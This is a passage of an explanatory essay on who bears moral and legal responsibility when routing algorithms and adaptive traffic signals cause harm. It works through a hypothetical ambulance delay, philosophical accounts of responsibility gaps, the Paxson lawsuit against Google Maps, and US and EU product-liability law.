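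The ex ante view easily permits air travel, but it has trouble with risks that are certain to kill someone. If the city knew that Mrs Lee would be the patient who died, her complaint would be enough to reject the timings. It seems odd that the city can weaken her complaint by not knowing her name. Supporters answer that everyone has to live with some risk, and that a policy can be fair to each person if it was a good bet for each at the start. Scanlon originally refused to discount complaints by the probability of harm, but later accepted that this was a mistake.

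Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), adds that each stage of a policy must be justifiable too. Otherwise doctors could choose people by lottery for deadly experiments, as long as the research improved everyone's chances of survival, judged before the lottery. The city doesn't know who the patients will be when it approves the timings of traffic lights, but an ambulance waiting at a red light has a particular patient inside, who is being delayed so that some drivers can save a few seconds. Even someone who accepts the policy as a gamble can reject the decision to keep that ambulance waiting if the city could have detected it.

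Applying the ex ante test to Waymo means checking whether its cars raise anyone's risk. The separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists suggest that these groups are safer, which the overall average could not have shown. No similar figures exist for road workers or patients in ambulances.

### Four tests used in practice

Regulators, who rarely cite Scanlon, use tests that combine average results and individual protection in different proportions. The new timings fail four of the best-known tests, for different reasons.

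| Test | What it asks | Result for the new timings |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Are the total benefits worth more than the total costs? | Fail if deaths count, pass if only minutes do |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Could the city reduce the risk further at a reasonable cost? | Fail until the city protects the ambulances |
| Positive risk balance | Is there less harm than before? | Fail if late ambulances count as harm |
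| Vision Zero | Does the design accept deaths or serious injuries? | Fail in principle, but its statistics may miss the deaths |

Cost-benefit analysis expresses time and safety in money. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses a similar value.

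The timings save about 24,300 vehicle-hours a year, worth about $490,000 at $20 an hour. One death every two years costs $6.5 million a year, so the timings fail a cost-benefit test badly. They would pass only if they caused less than about one death every 27 years. The city's evaluation went wrong because it treated a minute in an ambulance as equal to a minute in a car. A better calculation would have avoided this mistake and could still have used averages. But under cost-benefit analysis, the deaths would be acceptable if the road had fourteen times the traffic and the same number of ambulances.

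**As low as reasonably practicable**, or ALARP, is the British approach to workplace and railway safety. Whoever creates a risk must reduce it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test favours safety and directs attention to alternatives. Suppose the city adds signal pre-emption, which gives ambulances a green light. If each run then delays 40 other vehicles by 30 seconds, drivers lose 240 minutes a day. They keep 3,760 of their 4,000 minutes, and the ambulances lose no time. Even after adding the price of the equipment, the city would struggle to call the burden grossly disproportionate.

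Waymo would also need more than a good average to satisfy ALARP. If a better way to recognise road cones were available at a reasonable price, the company would have to adopt it, however few people its cars had injured.

**Positive risk balance** is a test from the German government's ethics commission on automated driving, which said in 2017 that authorities should license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Waymo would meet this test on the streets its injury figures cover. The test wasn't written for traffic lights, but the city could use it to compare harm under the old and new timings. It might find no change if it counted only crashes, but if it counted patients it would find about one extra death every two years and no lives saved. Shorter journeys don't offset deaths under this test.

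A positive balance still allows some risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) explains that developers can reduce the risk from automated vehicles but can't eliminate it, because a car cautious enough to avoid all risk would provide little mobility. It warns that rules that require absolute safety could leave developers unsure of the law or keep the technology off the road.

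Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, with the long-term goal that nobody should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic. Under the policy, engineers share responsibility with drivers and design for human error, for example by replacing junctions with roundabouts or separating oncoming traffic. They don't have to close every dangerous road at once, although the goal might seem to require this. The policy also rejects the idea that faster journeys can make up for deaths, so it rules out the reasoning behind the new timings.

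Vision Zero may not detect the problem, because road-death statistics count people who die in crashes. If a late ambulance was going to a crash, the victim's death would count, and many versions of Vision Zero include emergency care after a crash. If it was going to somebody with a heart attack at home, the death would be recorded as heart disease, so the city could reach zero road deaths on this street and still lose a patient every two years.

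## Who is responsible when nobody made the decision

In the signal example, the new timings save each driver 6 seconds and delay each ambulance by 90 seconds. If an engineer had set those timings, the city would know whom to ask about them. But adaptive signals can change their own timings without anyone's approval. Philosophers and political scientists disagree about who is responsible for the harm in such cases, and some think it may be nobody.

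### One red light

Suppose the city bought its traffic-signal software from a vendor. The vendor's engineers designed the software to minimise total delay, and it counts an ambulance as one vehicle. The city's contract requires shorter average journeys and doesn't mention ambulances. The vendor sells signal pre-emption for ambulances as an optional extra. The traffic department, which runs the lights, and the ambulance service, which would have to fit transmitters to its vehicles, must both apply for it, and neither has.

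At 5:40 one evening, the software gives the main road more green time and a side street less. An ambulance on the side street is heading to Mrs Lee, who is in cardiac arrest. It waits behind a queue of cars for 90 seconds longer than it would have under the old timings, and Mrs Lee dies. No city employee has approved or even seen the new timings.

People decided what the software would minimise, what the contract would require and whether anyone would check the results, even though nobody decided that this ambulance should wait.

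### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. He argued that the usual answers, which hold either the person at the top or the whole group responsible, distort the idea of responsibility. In Mrs Lee's case, they would mean blaming either a mayor who had never heard of pre-emption or every city employee equally.

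Dennis Thompson proposed judging each person separately, a method he develops further in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). Under this method, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion.

It is hard to say who caused a harm when several parties failed to prevent it. Neither the traffic department nor the ambulance service applied, and an application from only one of them would have changed nothing. If an omission causes a harm only when the harm would not have happened without it, neither omission caused the delay. Thompson therefore uses a wider test, in which an omission also counts if it would have been necessary for the harm in the absence of any other sufficient cause. Both omissions count under this test, because if either party had applied, the delay would have depended on whether the other did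 too.

On his account, ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An official doesn't need to have foreseen the particular mistake to be responsible for it, as long as she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Anyone who knew that the software counted an ambulance as one vehicle could have predicted that some ambulances would have to wait for cars, even though nobody could have predicted that Mrs Lee's ambulance would be at that light at 5:40.

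Thompson accepts that individual blame has limits. In a large organisation, the harm can seem far out of proportion to any one person's mistake, or even to all the mistakes together. An official who forgot to ask about ambulances at a meeting did something wrong, but it would be strange to treat her as if she had killed someone.

People can also overlook a problem because each thinks it is somebody else's. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, describe such a grey area between the analysts who design decision software and the managers who use it, with vehicle routing as their main example. The analysts can't anticipate every local exception, and the managers who know the exceptions may not know what the software assumes. Mrs Lee's city may have assumed any traffic system would give ambulances priority, while the vendor may have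 assumed the city would ask for priority if it wanted it.

Bellenguez and her co-authors also warn of "ethical deskilling", in which managers who see their work mainly through the software lose practice in noticing what it leaves out. They base this warning on how such tools work, and don't measure changes in managers' judgement.

### What software adds to the problem

Many hands can hide responsibility in any large organisation. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed it among four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a team that includes Nissenbaum, applied her list to machine learning. The other three barriers are:

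- **Bugs.** Developers treat software errors as unavoidable, and so as nobody's fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine as if it were a moral agent.
- **Ownership without liability.** Software companies own their products but deny responsibility for what the products do, often in terms that users have to accept.

All three barriers could appear after Mrs Lee's death. The vendor might call the delay a bug, although the software minimised total delay as its designers intended. The city might say that the system chose the timings, and the contract might exempt the vendor from responsibility for their effects. According to Nissenbaum, these barriers make it easier for people who are to blame to avoid coming forward, but they don't prove that nobody is to blame.

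Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that when a machine learns, there may be nobody to blame. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, the operator knows from the manual what to expect. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. But a machine that goes on learning after the sale changes its own behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Blaming either would be unjust, which leaves a responsibility gap.

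One of Matthias's examples is similar to a traffic light. A lift in an office tower learns to reduce waiting times but leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will eventually reach its minimum, yet it couldn't have predicted this wait. Matthias adds that good statistics don't settle who is responsible. Even if 97% of lifts ran within 1% of their best performance, errors could still happen. Some errors are also unavoidable, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to try things that turn out badly.

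The argument has a weak point, which Matthias partly concedes in a footnote. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers. The same would apply to the signal vendor, which could have warned the city that ambulances might be late, even without knowing which one. Matthias also thinks society can't do without learning machines and may have no safe alternative. Mrs Lee's city had one in pre-emption, which overrides the software's timings whatever the software has learned.

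Much signal software also doesn't learn in his sense. If it applies a fixed formula to new traffic measurements, the ordinary rule holds. The software worked as specified, so the city is responsible as its operator.

### Blaming the nearest person

When responsibility is hard to trace, the blame can fall on whoever was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly hold someone responsible who had little control over what happened. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, describes the moral crumple zone as protecting the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver.

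Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in 2018 shows how hard such cases can be to judge. Macrae reports that the operator, whose job was to watch the road, often looked down, and that her phone was apparently streaming a television show. The software had detected the victim, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before, when the car was about 3.5 metres away. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, had no system for checking that they stayed alert, and let them drive for four and a half hours before a compulsory break. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company.

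The safety driver was at fault, because an attentive driver might have had several seconds to react. But the company designed a job that required one person to stay alert for hours while the car drove itself. If she takes all the blame, nobody has to answer for that design.

In Mrs Lee's case, the nearest person is the ambulance driver. The family might ask why the driver didn't get round the queue, and the city might find that question easier to deal with than one about its contract. Elish's evidence comes from prominent accidents, so it doesn't establish how often people misplace blame in this way. After a silent failure, the driver may escape blame, but only because nobody knows there was a failure.

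### Is there a gap at all?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides philosophers into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them but aren't very worried, and those who think they are a serious problem. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, is one of the doubters. One argument for this position is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict how it will turn out, as when an owner knows that her dog bites but not whom it will bite.

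Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that responsibility gaps exist but think society can tolerate them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) summarise Simpson and Müller's argument in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. A bridge sometimes collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and people accept that nobody is to blame. The same can be true of AI if its makers reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person and make failures as rare as the technology allows.

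This argument wouldn't excuse anyone in Mrs Lee's case. The new timings raised the risk to patients, and the vendor already sold the equipment that would have protected them.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some accidents are nobody's fault, but reply that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to prove, because engineers have settled standards of care for bridges but people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI. This is a good reply for new kinds of machine, but it is weaker for ambulances at traffic lights because many cities already use signal pre-emption.

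They also argue that the debate has run together four different gaps, which can arise even with software that doesn't learn:

- **Culpability.** Nobody deserves blame, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented the harm. Mrs Lee's case probably has no such gap.
- **Moral accountability.** People can't explain to one another why they acted as they did. The traffic engineer can't tell the ambulance crew why the light stayed red.
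- **Public accountability.** Citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. Mrs Lee's family asks the city, which refers them to the vendor, which says its formula is a trade secret.
- **Active responsibility.** People don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The vendor's engineers think of their job as reducing delay, and regard ambulances as the city's concern.

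Finding someone to blame closes only the first of these gaps. If the city dismissed its traffic engineer, the family still wouldn't know how the software worked, and the next city to buy it could make the same mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control", which means designing the machines and people's roles together so that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and abilities. They only outline how this would work.

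*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. If two ambulances reach a junction from different directions and only one can go first, someone will suffer either way. Letting a machine choose could spare a dispatcher the burden of that decision. But choosing between reaching a cardiac arrest patient sooner and saving drivers a few seconds isn't tragic in this sense, because one option is clearly better.

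### What each party could have known and changed

Whether there is a gap in responsibility in Mrs Lee's case depends on what each party could have foreseen and what it could have done. The table also lists who benefited and who could fix the problem.

| Party | Knowledge | Control | Benefit | Power to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's engineers | Could foresee that some ambulances would wait for cars | Wrote the objective | Their pay | Could give ambulances more weight in every city |
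| Vendor's managers | Knew that ambulances need priority, because they sold it | Made pre-emption an optional extra | The sale, and perhaps a later upgrade | Could include it as standard |
| Officials who signed the contract | Could have asked what the software minimised | Set the requirements | Credit for shorter journeys | Could renegotiate, slowly |
| Traffic department | Could have looked at the timings | Let the software act without approval | Less manual work | Could restore the old timings within hours |
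| Ambulance managers | Had records of slower journeys | Could make only half of the application | None | Could apply and warn the traffic department |
| Ambulance driver | Saw a red light | Almost none | None | Could report the delay |
| Other drivers | None | None | 6 seconds a trip | None |

The ambulance managers could have discovered the delay within a week by comparing average journey times. Suppose journey times on this road typically vary by about 3 minutes from one run to the next. With 12 runs a day, or 84 a week, the weekly average would typically vary by only about 20 seconds (180/√84), so a 90-second rise would stand out.

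The deaths would be much harder to find. If the timings caused one extra death every two years, and about a quarter of these patients die anyway, chance variation could hide the effect for more than a century. The managers could reasonably say they didn't know the timings were killing people, but after the first week or two they could no longer reasonably claim that they had no way to find out about the delay.

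Responsibility can therefore change over time. On the first day, the vendor and the officials who signed the contract are most responsible, because they could have foreseen the problem before the lights were switched on. A month later, the traffic department and the ambulance managers share more of the responsibility, because by then they could have found the delay and acted on it.

Who benefits from a harm is a poor guide to who is to blame for it. The other drivers gained from Mrs Lee's delay, but they did not know about it and could not have prevented it. Benefit is a better guide to who should pay for repairs, and a city could reasonably charge road users for pre-emption. The vendor's gain matters more, because a company that earns money from an upgrade has less reason to make the basic version safe.

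### Where the accounts disagree

The accounts differ most when the facts change. The table applies four of the accounts to three cases: the original, one in which the software learned its timings by trial and error, and one in which the city bought and tested pre-emption but unforeseeable radio interference blocked it.

| Account | Fixed formula, no pre-emption | Learned timings, no pre-emption | Pre-emption blocked by interference |
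|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | Several people, each in part | The same people | Nobody, if all took reasonable care |
| Matthias | The city, as operator | Nobody, for this particular delay | Nobody |
| Simpson and Müller | Whoever left out a feasible precaution | The same people | Nobody, and this is acceptable |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Someone is to blame, and the city owes an explanation | The same, though the explanation is harder to give | Perhaps nobody is to blame, but the city still owes an explanation |

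The dispute over learned timings is whether people must be able to foresee a particular error, or only errors of that kind, to be responsible for it. Thompson's answer is more convincing in Mrs Lee's case. The ambulance waited because people had chosen an objective that would tend to delay ambulances however the software learned to pursue it.

Matthias has a stronger case when the learning itself produces something new. For example, the software might learn that a four-minute red light on a side street reduces total delay because drivers start to avoid the street. Its designers may never have imagined this. Even then, a limit on how long a light can stay red would be an ordinary precaution, so the responsibility gap exists only if nobody could have been expected to think of one.

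Elish's work instead concerns who will actually get the blame. In all three versions it could be the ambulance driver, although none of these accounts gives a good reason to hold her responsible.

### When a public body buys the decision

A city that buys signal software gives some of its discretion to the people who write it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research by Stavros Zouridis and colleagues, who found that digital systems have moved discretion from officials who deal with the public to programmers and data analysts. A driver can ask a police officer at a junction why she held up the traffic, but the programmer who decided how much priority an ambulance gets may work for a private company that doesn't answer to voters and may refuse to disclose how its system works.

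Leaving decisions to officers on the street has problems too, since they may follow no protocol, as in Gurugram. A programmed rule at least treats similar cases alike, and a city can publish it.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, criticises the usual remedy of having a person review the software's output. He cites Los Angeles and New York, which use AI to adjust traffic signals, as examples of governments in effect delegating authority. A reviewer at the end of the process sees a timing plan but may not see the objective and weights behind it. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to visible results when people made the important choices earlier, during design and authorisation.

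He wants governments to decide, before they deploy a system, what it may optimise, what data it may use, when it may act alone, and when someone must review it or shut it down. Vendors would have to show that their product stays within these limits before winning a contract. Mrs Lee's city could have written a limit on ambulance delays into its contract and required the signals to return to the old timings if a run exceeded it.

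Santoro's article is an opinion piece whose main example is an imaginary city, so it offers no evidence that such contracts work. The contracts also depend on officials who know what to ask for. Jefferson County's school district, for example, was unsure of several assumptions behind its own bus routes.

He also distinguishes administrative errors, such as poor calibration, from political ones, such as failing to decide whose interests come first. How much weight to give an ambulance's time is a political question, so elected councillors should answer it. Bellenguez and her co-authors similarly argue that software analysts have neither the training nor the mandate to settle political disputes.

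### Responsible but not accountable

Now suppose that a neighbour gives Mrs Lee chest compressions until the ambulance arrives, and she survives, so the delay becomes a near miss. The vendor and the city made the same choices and had the same chance to foresee the danger, so they were just as careless. But they are even less likely to have to explain themselves.

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens provides a definition that explains why. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote him, accountability is a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. After Mrs Lee's near miss, most of this is missing:

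- **Actor.** There are several, including the vendor and the traffic department.
- **Forum.** No coroner is involved, because nobody died, and the city council has no reason to hold a hearing.
- **Questions.** Nobody asks any, because the record shows an ambulance that arrived and a patient who lived.
- **Consequences.** There are none, and the timings stay in place for the next patient.

Cooper and colleagues argue that people harmed through someone's blameworthy action almost always deserve a place in the forum. After a near miss, nobody has that claim. They also allow for a forum of people exposed to a higher risk, or of journalists, elected officials and regulators acting on their behalf. But all of these people first have to learn that something happened.

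Even a death doesn't guarantee that any body will require the city to explain itself. If nobody traces Mrs Lee's death to the routing failure, the city has no more to explain than if she had lived.

Thompson proposes that an organisation appoint overseers in advance, with a duty to look for weaknesses in its structure and to change them or recommend changes. If they fail to do this, everyone knows whom to hold responsible without tracing each harm, however many people contributed to the disaster. The overseers need to be independent and knowledgeable, and Thompson admits that these requirements can conflict. A former employee of the vendor would understand the signal software best, but might be reluctant to criticise old colleagues.

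The city could give one official the duty of comparing ambulance times every week and reporting any rise to a council committee, which could then ask questions before anyone died. If the official checked 100 roads like Mrs Lee's and flagged every rise of more than 40 seconds, which is twice the typical chance variation, she would have about two false alarms a week. That is manageable if the city gives her time to investigate them. Without that time, she might start to ignore the alarms, including those caused by real delays.

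## Courts and statutes: who can be made to pay or to explain

To get compensation or an explanation, an injured person or a bereaved family needs a law that gives them a claim against a specific party. In the United States, the lawsuit over Philip Paxson's death raises most of the open questions about navigation apps.

### The bridge over Snow Creek

Part of a bridge over Snow Creek in Hickory, North Carolina, collapsed in 2013, and nobody repaired it. Schoenbaum (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, describes emails that a local resident exchanged with Google in 2020. In September she used the "suggest an edit" feature in Google Maps to report that the app was directing drivers over the collapsed bridge. Google confirmed in November that it had received a report from her and was reviewing it.

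On the evening of 30 September 2022, Paxson stayed behind to clean up after his daughter's ninth birthday party, at a house he hadn't visited before, about ten minutes' drive from his home. According to the family's account, summarised in McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father’s Death* (2023), Google Maps directed him over the bridge. His Jeep went off the edge in the dark and rain and fell about 20 feet into the creek, where he drowned. In WSOC-TV's *‘Unimaginable and horrific’* (2023), the family's lawyers say that more than ten hours passed before anyone found him.

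State troopers found no barriers or warning signs at the bridge. According to Mahoning Matters, the Highway Patrol said barricades normally blocked the bridge but were missing that night after vandals damaged them. Schoenbaum adds that neither state nor local officials maintained the bridge, and that the original developer's company had dissolved.

In September 2023 Paxson's widow, Alicia, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in Wake County Superior Court. She also sued two companies and a man who, she says, owned or controlled the bridge or the land around it. She accuses them all of negligence and of consciously disregarding other people's safety, which could entitle her to punitive damages as well as compensation.

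One of her allegations is that Google should have noticed, from data it already had, that no driver had crossed the bridge since 2013. A lack of traffic can be detected without anyone sending in a report, but it is weak evidence on a road that hardly anyone uses. The family's law firm, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky, says other drivers "narrowly escaped the same fate". That would mean there were near misses at the bridge before Paxson died, but the claim comes from lawyers for one side.

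The family also says the map still showed the road as passable in April 2023, six months after their lawyers had reported the death to Google. SFGATE reporters found the app still recommending the bridge after the lawsuit began, according to an SFGATE article reposted by Hiru News. The route appeared to change later the same day. Google told the Associated Press that it had "the deepest sympathies" for the family, aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit.

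The emails are good evidence that a warning reached Google, but the claim that Google ignored it is still an allegation. Press accounts report no verdict, settlement or ruling on Google's liability, and only the court file could confirm whether the case is still open.

### Did Google owe a duty of care?

To win a negligence case, a person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused them actual damage. In *Rosenberg v. Harwood*, a court in Utah considered whether Google owed such a duty for Google Maps.

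Lauren Rosenberg followed walking directions that took her across a busy rural highway with no pavement, and a car hit her. She sued the driver and Google. Warner Norcross + Judd's *Google Maps Shows the Path to Avoiding Liability for User Injuries* names the judge, Deno Himonas, who dismissed her claims against Google in May 2011. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Utah Trial Court Rejects “Negligent Directions” Claim Against Google* reproduces his reasoning, which weighed four factors:

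- **Relationship.** Google had no contract or special relationship with Rosenberg, and courts rarely find that a publisher owes a duty to the general public.
- **Foreseeability.** This favoured Rosenberg, because a company that sends people along a dangerous road can foresee that one of them might get hurt.
- **Likelihood.** Injury was unlikely, because a pedestrian who looks before crossing will usually be safe.
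- **Policy.** A duty to check every part of every route would be a heavy burden, and Google could owe compensation to an unlimited number of people.

Rosenberg argued that Google was not a publisher, because it had given the directions to her alone. The judge replied that anybody who entered the same two places would get the same directions. This reasoning is weaker for a modern app, because its route may depend on traffic in the past few minutes, though two people who ask at the same moment will still usually get the same route.

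The judge also used the Hand formula, named after another American judge, Learned Hand. It treats a failure to take a precaution as careless if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. In Rosenberg, B was the cost of investigating every walking route in the world, and P was small.

The result changes if the precaution is to check reports of missing bridges. Suppose checking a report costs $50, and ignoring a true one leads to a death one time in 1,000. With a life valued at $13 million, the expected loss from ignoring a true report is $13,000. Even if 99 of every 100 reports were false, checking all 100 would cost only $5,000, so a company that didn't check them would fail the test. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the resident's emails matter. Paxson's family only has to argue that Google should have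 acted on a warning about this bridge, not that it should have inspected every bridge.

The danger also differed, because Rosenberg could see the traffic, whereas Paxson may have had no chance to see the gap. Google could still cite the judge's view that it is a publisher, but a Utah trial court's decision doesn't bind a court in North Carolina.

Balasubramani (2011), in *Injured Pedestrian Can't Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information*, called the ruling a good win for Google but suggested that a company selling a GPS service might fare worse, because it has paying customers and arguably deals with each of them individually. Payment seems a poor reason to treat two drivers differently if the same instruction leads both over the same missing bridge.

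### Is a map a product or information?

American law usually makes it easier to recover damages for a defective product than for bad information. In many states the maker of a defective product is strictly liable, meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. Someone hurt by following bad advice in a book rarely has a claim against the publisher.

Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned an airliner that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. A federal appeals court agreed that the landing chart was defective because two of its drawings appeared to use the same scale but didn't, although the printed numbers were correct. *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983) concerned a chart that wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at an airport in West Virginia.

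*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) is the most relevant of these cases to navigation apps. The appeals court upheld the verdict against Jeppesen, which had made and sold a chart of a landing procedure, even though the chart followed the government's own faulty design. By the same reasoning, an app company couldn't escape liability just because a county had supplied the wrong road data.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), by contrast, the court held that the ideas in an encyclopedia weren't a product. Two people had picked and eaten wild mushrooms after consulting the book, and both needed liver transplants. The court compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. It also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might count as a product.

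A navigation app is more like the compass than the mushroom book, because a reader can check the book against other sources before dinner, while a driver has to act on "turn right" within seconds. Lowering the Bar's *Judge Dismisses Google-Walking-Directions Case* (2011) notes that the chart cases involved technical material for a small group of users, a difference that helps Google. This is a reason to expect more care from a pilot than from an ordinary driver, but not obviously a reason to expect less from the company.

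American courts have become more willing to treat software as a product. Sanchez (2026), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, notes that the current Restatement of product liability law, an influential summary by legal scholars, allows some intangible things to count as products but excludes services. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that a federal judge in Florida let claims proceed in May 2025 over a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide. She allowed the product claims only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its messages. That line is hard to draw for routing software, because its design determines which route it recommends.

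Whether Google Maps is a product matters less for Paxson's family than it would elsewhere, because North Carolina doesn't allow strict liability in product cases. Even if Google Maps is a product, the family has to prove negligence or breach of warranty.

### Does Section 230 protect the provider?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post. Courts may not treat a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another party provided (Internet Cases, *Section 230 immunity did not protect Omegle in product liability lawsuit*).

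In a case about a missing bridge, Google might argue that the error came from a road authority's data or a user's report. The family could answer that Google calculated the route itself. The family's argument looks stronger for directions, because no outside party chose the route that sent Paxson over Snow Creek. It is less clear which argument is stronger when a user reports a false closure and the app displays it unchanged.

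The resident's emailed warnings are among the family's best evidence of negligence, but they might not help if Section 230 covered the route. Since a 1997 case against America Online, courts have generally held that Section 230 protects a service even after someone has told it about harmful material.

Recent decisions have allowed injured people to sue over a product's design despite Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at over 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. The appeals court let the case continue because the parents were suing Snap as the filter's designer. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled similarly on Instagram, holding that the alleged harm came from the platform's design rather than its content (Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects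 Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026)). The decision was unanimous, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Must Face Massachusetts Youth Addiction Lawsuit* (2026).

*With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) criticises the Massachusetts court for interpreting the statute afresh after more than a thousand earlier decisions. The technology industry is also resisting this trend. In August, CCIA (2026), a trade association to which Google belongs, urged a court to review a ruling that had let a suit over users' advertisements proceed, arguing that Section 230 protects companies that provide "neutral tools". A router chooses the route itself, although it may look neutral because it treats every user alike. A tool for posting advertisements leaves the choice of content to the advertiser.

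A company can also dispute whether a state's courts may hear the case. TikTok argued before North Carolina's Supreme Court that it had not designed its features in the state or tailored them to people there (News From the States). The court didn't rule on the day of the hearing, according to ABC11's *North Carolina Supreme Court hears arguments in TikTok lawsuit*. This defence would be harder for a navigation company to make, because directions over a bridge in Hickory concern only North Carolina.

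### When several people caused the crash

Paxson might be alive if Google had removed the bridge from its map, if the bridge's owner had repaired it, or if someone had replaced the barricades. A harm can have several legal causes, so Google couldn't defend itself just by pointing to the missing barricades. It could argue that the vandals' actions were so unexpected that they broke the chain of causation, but a company that knows a bridge is missing can reasonably expect that barriers will sometimes be missing too.

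The driver's own conduct may matter more. North Carolina is one of the few states that still apply contributory negligence, under which an injured person who was even slightly careless can lose the whole claim. If a jury valued a driver's death at $6 million and found him 10% to blame because he drove too fast for the rain, his family would receive $5.4 million in most states. In North Carolina they would receive nothing if the company was merely careless, but the full $6 million if it acted wilfully or with gross negligence, because contributory negligence is not a defence to such conduct. Nobody has established that Paxson was careless, but the possibility gives his family another reason to allege more than ordinary carelessness by the company.

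If the jury found both Google and the bridge's owner liable, the family could collect the full amount from either. This protects the family if the owner has no money. It also gives families a reason to sue the richest company involved, even if someone else was more to blame. One of the family's lawyers told NewsNation that "no one wanted to take responsibility for this road".

When a public body owns the road, immunity may limit the claim. Land Line's *Truck driver sues city after street swallows part of her truck* explains the rules in Pennsylvania, where a lorry driver is suing Pittsburgh and its water authority over a sinkhole. Cities there are generally immune, but the law makes an exception for utility services. She must show that the defendants knew or should have known about the danger in time to act, and state law caps damages against local agencies at $500,000. A family could face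 a similar cap after a death on a public bridge, but a claim against the app company would have no such limit. In the Bareilly case, however, the police named public engineers as suspects.

#### When nobody can prove what the delay did

Causation is harder to prove when the harm comes from delay. After an ambulance ran into a dead end in Wingate, WSOC-TV tested the directions and confirmed that Google was sending drivers along two private roads. The error is well documented, but if the patient had died, his family would still have had to show that he would probably have lived if the ambulance had come sooner.

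In civil cases "probably" means a chance of more than 50%. Suppose a delay multiplies the death rate by R. The chance that a particular death was one of the additional ones is then roughly:

chance that the delay caused this death = (R − 1)/R

The probability that the delay caused a particular death exceeds 50% only if the delay more than doubled the risk of dying. For each death in the marathon study, that probability is about 12%, which would fall far short. A family could therefore lose even after proving that the city delayed the ambulance and that such delays kill people.

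Some states allow a claim for a lost chance, mainly in medical cases. A claim for losing a 12% chance of avoiding a $6 million loss would be worth $720,000. In *Parkes v. Hermann* (2020), North Carolina's Supreme Court refused to allow such a claim by a stroke patient, although prompt treatment would have given her a 40% chance of a better outcome. The usual argument for refusing these claims is that defendants should not pay for harm they probably didn't cause. But refusing them also means a defendant pays nothing for deaths like those on marathon days, which show up only in the statistics.

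### The European Union's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, a point in dispute in the United States. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must adopt it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. An app released before that date can keep changing every few weeks after it, so courts may have to decide whether an update has altered the app enough to count as a new product.

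Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, or as the law requires. The maker can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, if updates were within its control. A free app can also be a product under the directive, which excludes free software only if nobody supplies it in the course of business.

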